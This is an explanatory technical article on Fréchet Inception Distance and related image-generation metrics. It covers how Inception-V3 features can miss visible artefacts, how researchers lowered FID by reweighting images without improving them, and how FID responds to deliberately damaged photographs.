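# Visible image defects that Inception-V3 embeddings miss, and their effect on FID and related metrics

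## How Inception-V3 turns images into a score

Researchers usually rank image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. A lower FID counts as better. Inception-V3, a neural network that a team mostly at Google built in 2015 to name the object in a photograph, first converts each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, called its embedding or features. FID measures the distance between the two sets of embeddings, not between the pixels. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID, and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) still calls it a standard tool.

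FID and human viewers sometimes disagree. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated why. They suspected, among other things, that the 2,048 numbers in an Inception-V3 embedding need not capture details that are irrelevant to classifying photographs. If so, a generator could produce visible defects (artefacts), such as malformed eyes and smeared hands, with little effect on its FID. To judge whether this suspicion is right, one has to know how an image file is processed to produce the final score.

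### Why software scores the images

A generator turns random numbers into an image. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and is trained to fool a second, the discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise step by step. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but neither kind of generator has a single correct output, since a generated cat need not match any particular photograph. The builder instead wants to know whether thousands of generated cats look real and vary as much as real cats do.

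The obvious way to judge generated images is to ask people. Salimans and colleagues did this through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and found that the answers depended on the task setup and the workers' motivation. Workers who were shown their mistakes got better at spotting flaws, which made the same generator look worse. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, add that small differences in page design, pay and date make such studies hard to replicate.

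The number of images to be judged is another reason to use automatic scores. Heusel and colleagues computed FID after every 1,000 training updates of one type of GAN, using 50,000 images each time. Their best setting on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, reached its lowest FID after 225,000 updates. Evaluating a single training run up to that point took more than 11 million images, and they ran each setting eight times. Automatic scores are still meant to approximate human judgement, but *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) points out that researchers often need them where a large human study is impractical.

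### One image on its way through the network

Suppose a generator produces a 1024×1024-pixel portrait with one badly drawn eye. Inception-V3 was trained on 299×299-pixel crops, so the FID program first resizes every image, real or generated, to that size. The resized portrait consists of 299×299×3 = 268,203 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel.

The network then applies convolutions, each of which slides a small window, often 3×3 positions, across the grid. At each position, the convolution multiplies the values under the window by a set of learned weights and adds them up. The network sets negative sums to zero, and the resulting grid is called a feature map. An early map may have large values along vertical edges. Later layers take earlier maps as input, and their own maps can have large values at fur or wheels.

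*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) lists how the block changes shape. The first layer moves its windows two pixels at a time and produces 32 maps of 149×149 cells. Further layers shrink the grid to 35×35, then to 17×17 with 768 maps, and finally to 8×8 with 2,048 maps. Each cell of the last grid corresponds to a patch about 37 pixels wide, although its value also depends on the surrounding pixels. The bad eye might sit mainly in one or two of the 64 cells.

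Next comes an average. For each map $k$ the network adds up the 64 cell values $A^k_{ij}$ and divides by 64:

$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} A^k_{ij}$$

The 2,048 averages are the pool3 features, and they are the only information about the portrait that FID uses. To classify an image, Inception-V3 also computes a weighted sum of these features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusted the network's weights to make the correct label probable, and did not assess whether the pictures were well made. The trained network ranked the correct label first for 78.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs, using one crop of each.

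### From features to FID

One image has an embedding but no FID. The score needs a set of generated images, by convention 50,000, and a reference set of real ones. Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same when they agree on every expected value that one could compute from them. Nobody can check them all, so they kept two kinds, the means and the covariances. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian (the bell curve, here in 2,048 dimensions) has the highest entropy, which is to say that it assumes the least beyond those two things. They therefore treated each set of features as Gaussian and took the Fréchet distance between the two:

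$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the lists of average feature values for the real and the generated images. The first term subtracts one list from the other, squares the 2,048 differences and adds them up. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, which are 2,048-by-2,048 tables. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries.

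For a single feature with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ in real images and $\sigma_g$ in generated ones, the second term is $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g = (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$. It grows when the feature varies too little or too much in the generated images. With many features, it also grows when two of them rise together in real images but not in generated ones.

FID also has a geometric interpretation. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam et al., 2024) gives the general definition of the distance between two clouds of points as the smallest average squared distance that can be achieved by pairing the points of one cloud with those of the other. The formula above is exactly equal to this quantity when both clouds are Gaussian. For other shapes, FID is the distance between two Gaussians fitted to the clouds.

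In 2022, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN, and measured an FID of 5.30, with a standard deviation of 0.04 over ten evaluations with different random seeds. Even real images can have an FID above zero. *FeaTok* (2026) reports an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's validation and training photographs. Two FIDs are comparable only if they were computed with the same number of images and the same copy of Inception-V3. The StyleGAN2 generator's FID was 11.65 with 5,000 images in each set instead of 50,000, and 3.69 with the copy of Inception-V3 that ships with the PyTorch software library.

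### Other scores from the same network

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proposed Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which follows the same steps as FID through the pool3 features but doesn't fit Gaussians to them. KID computes the similarity of two embeddings $x$ and $y$ as $(x \cdot y/2048 + 1)^3$, adds the average similarity within the real set to the average within the generated set, and subtracts twice the average across the sets. Because of the cube, KID compares skewness as well as means and covariances.

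The Inception Score, from Salimans and colleagues, uses the network's 1,000 class probabilities for each image. It is high when the network labels individual images confidently and the labels vary widely across the set. It is defined as $\exp(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p(y|x)\,\Vert\,p(y)))$, where KL measures how far one image's label probabilities are from the average over all images. The score uses the same resizing, network and averaging as FID but no reference set, which Heusel and colleagues saw as its main drawback.

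Precision and recall evaluate a generator with two scores instead of one. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) first computed them for generators, using clusters of Inception embeddings. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) instead draws a sphere around each real embedding, reaching to its third-nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated embeddings that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of real embeddings that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated embeddings.

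The 2019 version of precision and recall used VGG-16, a different ImageNet classifier, though Inception-V3 gave very similar results. Recent work such as *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) computes FID, precision and recall with one shared evaluation program, using Inception features for all three. Precision and recall then use the same embedding as FID, but not the mean and covariance.

### Where a defect can disappear

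The effect of the badly drawn eye can shrink at four stages: resizing the image, extracting the network's learned features, averaging them over position, and reducing the whole set of images to a mean and a covariance.

Resizing an image from 1024 to 299 pixels wide replaces about every twelve pixels with one. A flaw one or two pixels wide, such as a broken strand of hair, blends into the surrounding pixels or vanishes. Good resizing code blurs the image before it drops pixels, and blurs more for a larger reduction. Parmar and colleagues found in 2021 that the usual FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch did not adapt the blur, so fine detail turned into false jagged patterns, an effect called aliasing. Resizing can therefore add flaws as well as hide them. If the generator's images are only 256 pixels wide, the program enlarges them, so no pixels are lost.

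The learned features are the stage that most critics have in mind. Training rewarded Inception-V3 for giving the same label to a sharp husky and a blurred one, and so for features that change little between them. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, put the point in terms of information. If $q$ is the quality of an image $x$, and $\phi(x)$ its embedding, then

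$$I(q;x) \ge I(q;\phi(x))$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They conclude that a compression not designed to keep quality must lose some of it. The inequality is weaker than that. It rules out a gain, but it allows the two sides to be equal, and it holds for every embedding, including the one that Jia and colleagues propose. How much Inception-V3 actually loses is a question for experiments.

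Averaging over position dilutes a local defect, because one altered cell counts for only a sixty-fourth of the result, and it discards the defect's location. Rearranging a map's 64 values does not change their average. An eye moved to the chin can still change the average, because neighbouring cells draw on overlapping parts of the image and their values would change too, but the move is detectable only if it changes the total amount of some feature. Jia and colleagues identify this averaging as a reason such scores respond weakly to localised artefacts. Spatial FID, a variant that *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* also reports, compares Inception features that retain their positions.

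The last reduction summarizes the whole set of embeddings by its mean and covariance. For 50,000 images, this reduces about 102 million numbers to about 2.1 million distinct ones. Two sets with the same mean and covariance get the same FID against a given reference set, even if they differ in other ways, such as how their points cluster. Such differences can occur because pool3 features are not Gaussian. Bińkowski and colleagues note that the values are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero, which no Gaussian would produce.

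### Two ways to fail

These stages can fail in two ways. In the first, the images are visibly worse, but their pool3 features are nearly what they would have been without the defect. Resizing, the learned features and the averaging can all cause this, and no formula applied afterwards can correct it. In the second, the features do change, but the resulting score is misleading. The formula may cancel the change out, or the score may improve, because FID only measures closeness to the reference set of real images and a defect can happen to move the features towards that set. In this second case, the choice of real images matters as much as the formula.

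*APEX* (2026) describes the history of image scores using the same division between how images are represented and how their similarity is measured. Jayasumana and colleagues present it as a grid that crosses Inception or CLIP embeddings (CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions) with the Fréchet distance or a kernel distance, and they object to both halves of FID. A better distance can help only if the features captured the broken eye, in which case a better network may be unnecessary.

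A case from 2019 looks like the second failure. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four versions of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, that differed in training time and in how far they restricted variety. One version produced good faces with somewhat limited variety, and in another practically every face was broken, yet their FIDs were almost equal. Precision was much lower for the broken faces, so the damage was detectable in an ImageNet classifier's embedding, but greater variety offset it in FID. This evidence is imperfect because the precision values came from VGG-16, and the check that Inception-V3 behaves similarly used a different series of generators. Still, the case shows that a misleading FID does not by itself prove that the features are poor.

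### Two toy examples

The numbers in the following examples are invented, as illustrations of the arithmetic.

For the first, take a generator whose features match the reference set perfectly, and then add a defect to every image. The defect raises 20 of the 2,048 feature maps by 1, in one of their 64 cells. After averaging, each of the 20 features has moved by 1/64. The covariance stays the same, because every image has shifted by the same amount. The mean term of FID grows by

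$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{64}\right)^2 = \tfrac{20}{4096} \approx 0.005$$

which is an eighth of the standard deviation that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured between evaluations of one unchanged generator. Had the maps risen by 1 in all 64 cells, the term would have grown by 20. A defect confined to a sixty-fourth of the grid thus costs 4,096 times less than the same change everywhere, because the formula squares a difference that the averaging has already divided by 64. Rarity has a similar effect. If only one image in ten had the defect, the mean term would grow by about 0.00005.

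This result depends on the assumption of a perfect starting point. If the 20 features were each 0.1 too high before the defect appeared, the same defect would add about 0.067 to FID, roughly fourteen times as much. If they were each 0.1 too low, the defect would move them towards the real average and lower FID by about 0.058, even though it makes the images worse in exactly the same way.

The second example concerns only the statistics. Suppose there is one feature, and its values in the reference set follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the generated set, each value is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The generated values also have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance is $(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0$. Yet 38% of the reference values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a range in which the generator produces no values.

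KID also misses this difference. With a single feature, its similarity measure is $(xy+1)^3$, which expands to $1 + 3xy + 3x^2y^2 + x^3y^3$, so the result depends only on the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. These are 0, 1 and 0 in both sets. The sets first differ in the average of $x^4$, which is 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the generated values. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a paper on microscope images, warns that a low KID need not mean that a model covers the whole real distribution. Recall would expose the problem because the generated values repeat exactly, so their spheres have zero radius and recall is 0, while precision stays close to 1.

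Jayasumana and colleagues simulated a two-dimensional version. They split a Gaussian cloud into four parts and moved the parts progressively further apart, keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance to the original cloud, computed with FID's formula, stayed at 0.0. A kernel distance that is not limited to the first few moments rose from 0 to 244.9.

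## Which parts of an image FID responds to

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (ICLR 2023) tested how much Inception-V3's training task shapes FID. They mapped which regions of a generated image influence the score, then lowered the score by selecting among a generator's images without altering any of them. Most of the work used faces from StyleGAN2 generators trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portrait photographs.

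### Reasons to doubt the features

They had four reasons to doubt that distances between pool3 features match the differences people see. One was the size of the embedding. Earlier researchers had found feature spaces in which the distance between two images tracks how different they look. Those spaces have about 6 million dimensions, partly because they record where in the image each feature occurs, whereas pool3 has 2,048 dimensions and doesn't record positions. FID can't simply use a space that large, because the covariance matrix would have 36 trillion entries, far too many to estimate from 50,000 images.

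Another reason was the training task, which did not require the network to keep details irrelevant to classification. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also pointed out that pool3 is close to the class outputs, since the 1,000 class scores, or logits, are little more than weighted sums of its features. They computed FID from both the logits and the features for a series of StyleGAN2 training snapshots, and the two versions correlated almost perfectly. This is weak evidence, because most reasonable scores fall together as a generator trains. Reducing 2,048 numbers to 1,000 also discards at least 1,048 independent directions, in which pool3 could hold information that the class scores lack. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call the test only a guide and warn that it may not hold for other generators.

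The remaining reason is that ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. (CNNs are convolutional neural networks, such as Inception-V3.) Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people named the shape 95.9% of the time. The four ImageNet classifiers in the main experiment mostly named the texture: VGG-16 in 82.8% of cases, ResNet-50 in 77.9%, GoogLeNet in 68.8% and AlexNet in 57.1%. That experiment did not include Inception-V3, but GoogLeNet is its direct ancestor.

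The training images seem to matter more here than the network's design. Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. The share of the network's answers that matched an image's shape rather than its texture rose from 22% to 81%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They object that the test pictures had texture across the background as well as the object, which favored the texture label, and that the human participants answered by clicking silhouette icons. They removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away fine texture, and 83% after they cut each picture into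 a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. After a 6×6 shuffle, which leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide, it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, the shapes of parts rather than of the whole object. A newer training recipe raised the accuracy kept after the 6×6 shuffle from 28% to 62%.

The two accounts predict different responses to defects. If the features follow texture, a malformed eye changes them little as long as the skin and lashes look right. If they follow local shape, the malformed eye should change them noticeably, but an animal with correct parts in the wrong places might not. Neither team's main experiments included Inception-V3. Burgert and colleagues chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, which may make the networks look more robust than they are.

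### Mapping the influence of one image

Because a single image has no FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured the effect of adding one image to a large set. They computed the mean and covariance of the pool3 features for 50,000 real photographs and 49,999 generated images, and held these statistics fixed. They then passed one more generated image through Inception-V3 and updated the generated set's statistics with its features $f$. With $N = 50{,}000$, the new mean is

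$$\mu_g' = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mu_g + \frac{1}{N}\,f$$

and the covariance changes in a similar way. From the updated statistics they calculated FID.

The next step runs the calculation backwards. For every cell of the network's last 8×8 grid, they computed a gradient, which is the rate at which FID would change if the value $A^k_{ij}$ in that cell of feature map $k$ rose slightly. Squaring the gradients and averaging them over the 64 cells gives each feature map an influence $\alpha_k$:

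$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

Finally, they summed the 2,048 feature maps, each weighted by its influence, to get $M_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}$. They enlarged this 8×8 grid to the size of the image and coloured it from blue (low influence) to yellow (high influence). The procedure adapts Grad-CAM, a common technique for finding the image regions that influence a classifier's answer.

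The formula limits what such a map can reveal. Because pool3 averages each feature map over its 64 cells, the 64 gradients for one map are all equal, and the influence simplifies to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{4096}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial \phi_k}\right)^2$$

where $\phi_k$ is the averaged feature. The gradients therefore measure how much a feature matters but carry no information about where. All the location comes from $A^k$, so a region turns yellow when influential features are already strong there. A region without them stays blue even if a change could switch them on. Squaring also removes the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish changes that would raise FID from changes that would lower it.

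The influence also depends on the generator's existing errors. Raising feature $k$ by a small amount $\delta$ in the added image changes the mean term of FID by about $2(\mu_{g,k} - \mu_{r,k})\,\delta/N$. This change is zero when the generated and real averages agree, and the first-order change in the covariance term is also zero when the covariances agree. Features that StyleGAN2 already reproduces in the right amounts therefore get little weight. A blue (low-influence) face could mean that Inception-V3 has few features for faces, or that StyleGAN2 already matches the ones it has.

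Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the maps by splitting each image's pixels into a more important half and a less important half, according to the map, and adding Gaussian noise to one half at a time. Noise in the more important half raised FID more. The maps therefore identify regions where disturbing the image has a larger effect on FID, not only regions with steep gradients. However, the test covered only noise, which is a different kind of damage from a malformed eye.

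### Seat belts and bow ties

On the generated portraits, the yellow regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for a person or a face, but it does have classes for seat belts, bow ties, suits, lipstick and mortarboards (graduation caps). Inception-V3 has to divide its probability among the 1,000 classes whatever the picture contains, so it may classify a portrait taken in a car as "seat belt". The yellow region matched where the object named by the most probable class would be, even though the map was calculated without using the class prediction. Averaged over 50,000 generated portraits, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face.

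This pattern favours the explanation that Inception-V3 has few features for faces. Ordinary Grad-CAM maps highlighted similar areas. These maps show which regions led to a class prediction, and they do not depend on how StyleGAN2's images differ from real photographs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* and found that Inception-V3, like other convolutional networks, was sensitive to regions containing objects such as microphones, hats and sunglasses.

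Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call classes that fit an image poorly *fringe classes*, and the features behind them *fringe features*. Some of these are clearly irrelevant. For example, to get a very low FID on portraits, a generator must reproduce the features for "oboe" as often as they appear in the real photographs.

ImageNet does have several cat classes, and in the maps for LSUN Cat, a collection of cat pictures, the yellow regions lay mostly on the cat, although background objects such as washbasins still had some influence. How well FID covers the main subject therefore depends on whether ImageNet has a class for it.

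### Lowering FID by choosing images

If FID depends on features close to ImageNet classes, a generator's score should improve when its images fall into those classes as often as real images do. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested this with a fixed generator. They wanted to know how large the *perceptual null space* is, their term for the set of changes that alter FID without visibly changing the images.

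"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" first matches generated images to real ones by top-1 class, the class Inception-V3 rates most probable. It counts how many of 50,000 real photographs fall into each of the 1,000 classes, then generates images and discards any whose class already has that many. If 2,000 real portraits were classified as "bow tie", for example, the final set would also contain 2,000 generated portraits classified as "bow tie". This matching lowered FID on FFHQ from 5.30 to 4.70, and by 8.4% to 11.3% across five datasets.

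To check whether the sets had really improved, they computed the same Fréchet distance with other networks. The distance fell by 3.2% to 10.5% with ResNet-50, which was also trained to classify ImageNet. It fell by at most 3.2% with SwAV, which learned from images without labels, and by at most 2.1% with CLIP (FD-CLIP).

Yang and colleagues repeated the top-1 test with a public StyleGAN model for faces. FID fell from 2.81 to 2.65, while FD-CLIP, computed with a different version of CLIP, barely changed (10.34 before, 10.36 after). The distance computed with ConvNeXt, which is also an ImageNet classifier, did not fall either (78.03 before, 78.19 after), so training on ImageNet classes does not by itself make an embedding respond to this kind of selection.

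A ten per cent change in FID may be too small for people to see in the images, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues looked for a larger one. They generated 250,000 candidate faces and gave each a weight $w_i$. The weighted mean of the features is

$$\mu_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

and the weighted covariance follows the same pattern. Gradient descent adjusted the weights, typically for about 100,000 steps, to minimise the FID computed from these two quantities. They then drew 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities and allowing the same image to appear more than once. This is a milder manipulation than training a generator to minimise FID, since every image is one that the unchanged generator would have produced anyway.

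Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that FID on faces fell from 5.30 to 1.78, a 66.4% reduction, while FD-CLIP fell by only 4.3%. Results on the other datasets were similar.

| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, top-1 classes matched | FID, weighted draw | Change in KID, weighted draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −87.5% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −87.7% |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −87.1% |
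| LSUN Places (scenes) | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −95.8% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −94.1% |

The dog dataset is much smaller than the others. It supplied only 4,678 real photographs, and they used 25,000 candidates for it.

KID fell further than FID, although the weights were not chosen to reduce it. Standard KID compares moments only up to skewness, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried a kernel that is sensitive to all moments. With that kernel, the distance fell by 86.6% to 95.4%, and results were similar across a 64-fold range of the kernel's scale parameter. Neither kernel distance fits Gaussians, so the Gaussian assumption can't be the main cause of these drops, which leaves the embedding that all three scores share.

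A further experiment measured how many classes matter. For each image, the researchers replaced the 1,000 class probabilities with ones for the $N$ most probable classes and zeros for the rest. They then chose weights that matched the mean and covariance of these lists, which also matches how often classes occur together. On faces, $N = 10$ was enough for a large drop in FID, and with more classes the score levelled off slightly above 1.78. Classes from the middle of each image's ranking had much less influence. FD-CLIP stayed almost constant throughout. Choosing weights from the logits worked nearly as well as choosing them from the pool3 features. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation that the logits and pool3 features hold much the same information.

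### Did the selected sets improve?

No individual image got better, because the generator stayed the same. The selected set could still have been better if it contained fewer broken images or if its mix of contents was closer to that of the real photographs.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked whether images with larger weights had fewer visible defects by comparing the 10% of candidates with the largest weights to the 10% with the smallest. Random samples from both groups contained realistic images and images with clear artefacts, in apparently equal proportions. The procedure had cut FID by two-thirds on faces without reliably removing the defects a viewer would notice first. The researchers judged the samples by eye and report no count of artefacts, so there may be a small difference between the groups.

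The mix of contents is harder to dismiss, because a generator that draws too few hats does differ from the real photographs, and a distance between distributions should be lower for a set with the right number. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues would reply that many of the matched classes are coincidental, because a portrait labeled "oboe" need not show an oboe. The FD-CLIP result partly supports this. CLIP learned from captions, which do mention hats and glasses, so a much better mix of these objects should have lowered FD-CLIP by more than 4.3%.

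FD-CLIP also fell, however, by 11% on one of the datasets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe the improvement in FD-CLIP as an order of magnitude smaller than that in FID. This is true for faces but not for the 11% case, since even the largest fall in FID, 72.3% for LSUN Places, is less than seven times as big. Part of the fall in FID probably came from a real improvement in the mix of images, but most of it did not if FD-CLIP is a reliable measure.

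FD-CLIP is poor at detecting small defects. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed it with ViT-B/32, a small version of CLIP that first cuts the image into squares 32 pixels wide, and CLIP is trained on captions, which rarely mention a malformed eye. Even if the weighting had removed many such eyes, FD-CLIP might have changed very little, so the visual comparison is stronger evidence about artefacts.

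The experiment also runs in only one direction, selecting images to lower FID and then measuring FD-CLIP. Selecting images to lower one score will usually lower that score more than any other, whichever network it uses. The reverse experiment would select images to lower FD-CLIP and then measure FID. If FD-CLIP fell sharply while FID barely changed, a large null space would look like a property of any embedding of this size, not of Inception-V3 in particular. The weak effect of the middle-ranked classes shows that the top ImageNet classes have a special role within Inception-V3's features, but it doesn't show how CLIP compares.

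### Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2

The resampling experiments attack FID deliberately, but the same effect could occur by accident if some part of a generator's training favoured ImageNet features. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe they found such a case.

Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, designed a GAN whose discriminator learns to distinguish real from generated images using only the features that a fixed, pre-trained network extracts from them. They chose EfficientNet, an ImageNet classifier, as this network and avoided Inception so as not to tie training to FID. The method is called Projected FastGAN when it uses the generator of FastGAN, an earlier model. On 256×256 faces, Projected FastGAN reached an FID of 3.39 after 7.1 million training images, while StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 with extra data augmentation, reached 7.32 after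 10 million.

Sauer and colleagues found that people preferred the faces with the worse FID. They showed 28 participants pairs of sheets with nine images each, and asked which sheet was more faithful to the real data and which was more diverse. On faces, StyleGAN2-ADA, which had the worse FID, took 32% of all wins for fidelity and Projected FastGAN took 5%, with most of the rest going to real photographs. For diversity, the shares were 24% and 12%. Over all ten datasets, however, Projected FastGAN led on fidelity by 25% to 15%. Sauer and colleagues describe its faces as a failure case, with wrong proportions and artefacts in some samples despite the record FID.

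Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained a Projected FastGAN and a StyleGAN2 with roughly equal FID and similar recall. The Projected FastGAN faces had clearly more distortions, and their FD-CLIP was significantly higher. Yang and colleagues later asked 100 people to judge photorealism. StyleGAN2 scored 45% and Projected FastGAN 39%, although Projected FastGAN had the better FID (3.39, against 3.66 for StyleGAN2).

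There is good evidence that FID ranks this pair wrongly on faces, but the cause is less certain. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think ImageNet features leaked from the pre-trained network into the generator, which then reproduced the fringe features of the real photographs unusually well. They infer this from the disagreement between FID and FD-CLIP.

A leak of ImageNet features doesn't explain two results from Sauer and colleagues well. On faces, distances computed with networks trained without ImageNet labels were also lower for Projected FastGAN than for StyleGAN2-ADA (7.55 against 10.3 for FD-CLIP, and 0.85 against 1.24 for SwAV). The sliced Wasserstein distance between small image patches, which uses no neural network, gave the same order. These models did not have equal FIDs, and the version of CLIP was different, so the figures don't directly contradict the later comparison. But they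 do show that FD-CLIP disagreed with human viewers on the same kind of images, and that a leak of ImageNet features can't be the full explanation.

Sauer and colleagues trained their GAN on church images twice, once with a ResNet-50 from CLIP in front of the discriminator and once with an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50. The CLIP version had the lower FID, 3.80 against 4.40. If leaked ImageNet features were the main source of low FIDs, we would expect the ImageNet version to have the lower FID. This is one comparison on one dataset, and it doesn't test what happened on faces.

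### Equal scores for broken and intact cats

StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 have no pre-trained classifier in their discriminators, so a leak from one cannot explain a misleading score. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), which introduced StyleGAN2, shows two pairs of generators, one pair for cats and the other for cars. The generators in each pair have identical FIDs, but their images are visibly different, and one generator produces objects with the right overall shape more often.

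| Generator | FID | Precision | Recall | Perceptual path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, more often misshapen | 8.53 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 924 |
| Cats, more often cat-shaped | 8.53 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 387 |
| Cars, more often misshapen | 3.27 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 1485 |
| Cars, more often car-shaped | 3.27 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 437 |

The worse cat images came from the original StyleGAN and the better ones from an early training snapshot of StyleGAN2. The images are uncurated, but Karras and colleagues judged their quality themselves, without a panel of viewers.

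Only perceptual path length separates the pairs clearly. It measures how much the image changes when the generator's input changes slightly, and low values correlate with well-formed objects. It can't replace FID, because a generator that always produced the same image would have a perfect path length of zero.

Karras and colleagues blame the feature space rather than the formulas, and the precision and recall scores support them. These metrics do not fit Gaussians, yet they hardly differ within the pairs, and precision is slightly higher for the misshapen objects. They were computed with VGG-16, so the features of two different ImageNet classifiers did not reflect the difference. Karras and colleagues believe the cause is the texture bias that Geirhos and colleagues had reported, but they did not test this. Under that explanation, images with convincing fur may lie close together in feature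 space whatever the shape of the animal. The findings of Burgert and colleagues make it at least as plausible that the features capture the parts of a cat but not their arrangement. Averaging each feature map over all positions would add to that problem.

On LSUN Cat, the dataset where FID was most sensitive to the animal itself, a generator of misshapen cats still matched the FID of a better one. A yellow region on a sensitivity map therefore shows that the features there affect the score, but those features may still miss defects that people see in that region.

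### Where FID remains dependable

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still regard FID as useful. Large values are a quite reliable sign of failed training, and they consider the score highly dependable for tracking the convergence of a single training run. When developers adjust the settings of one model, a lower FID generally goes with better-looking images. They base this last point on personal communication with people who have trained more than 10,000 generative models, not on an experiment.

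They advise caution when two models differ substantially in architecture or training, because one may reproduce the fringe features better for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. They advise particular care when the generator's training uses a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They recommend using a network trained on an unrelated task instead, or at least confirming any improvement in FID with an embedding such as CLIP or SwAV. They say researchers should examine those embeddings critically too. On Sauer and colleagues' face images, both embeddings ranked the models in the same order as FID, while human viewers ranked them differently.

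## Images damaged on purpose: noise, blur, compression and resizing

When experimenters damage real photographs on purpose, they know exactly what they altered and can measure how much FID changes. Comparing two generators rarely shows which defect FID missed, because the generators differ in many ways at once.

### Damage to the whole image

The best evidence in FID's favour comes from tests of this kind. In 2017, Heusel and colleagues computed reference statistics from all the faces in CelebA, drew 50,000 of those faces at random, and damaged them in six ways, each at three rising strengths:

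- They blended each image with random noise, which made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the result.
- They blurred the images with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation was 1, 2 or 4 pixels.
- They drew five black rectangles at random positions, scaled to 25%, 50% or 75% of the image size.
- They twisted the centre of each image into a spiral, with increasing force.
- They turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white.
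- They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs.

FID rose at every step in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. The spiral is the most informative case because it bends the shapes in a face but leaves most of the colours in place, so pool3 features evidently respond to some deformations.

*M3-Score* (2026) reports a similar result for medical images. In a test on 500 brain scans with six strengths of noise and four of blur, FID ranked the strengths of each kind of damage perfectly.

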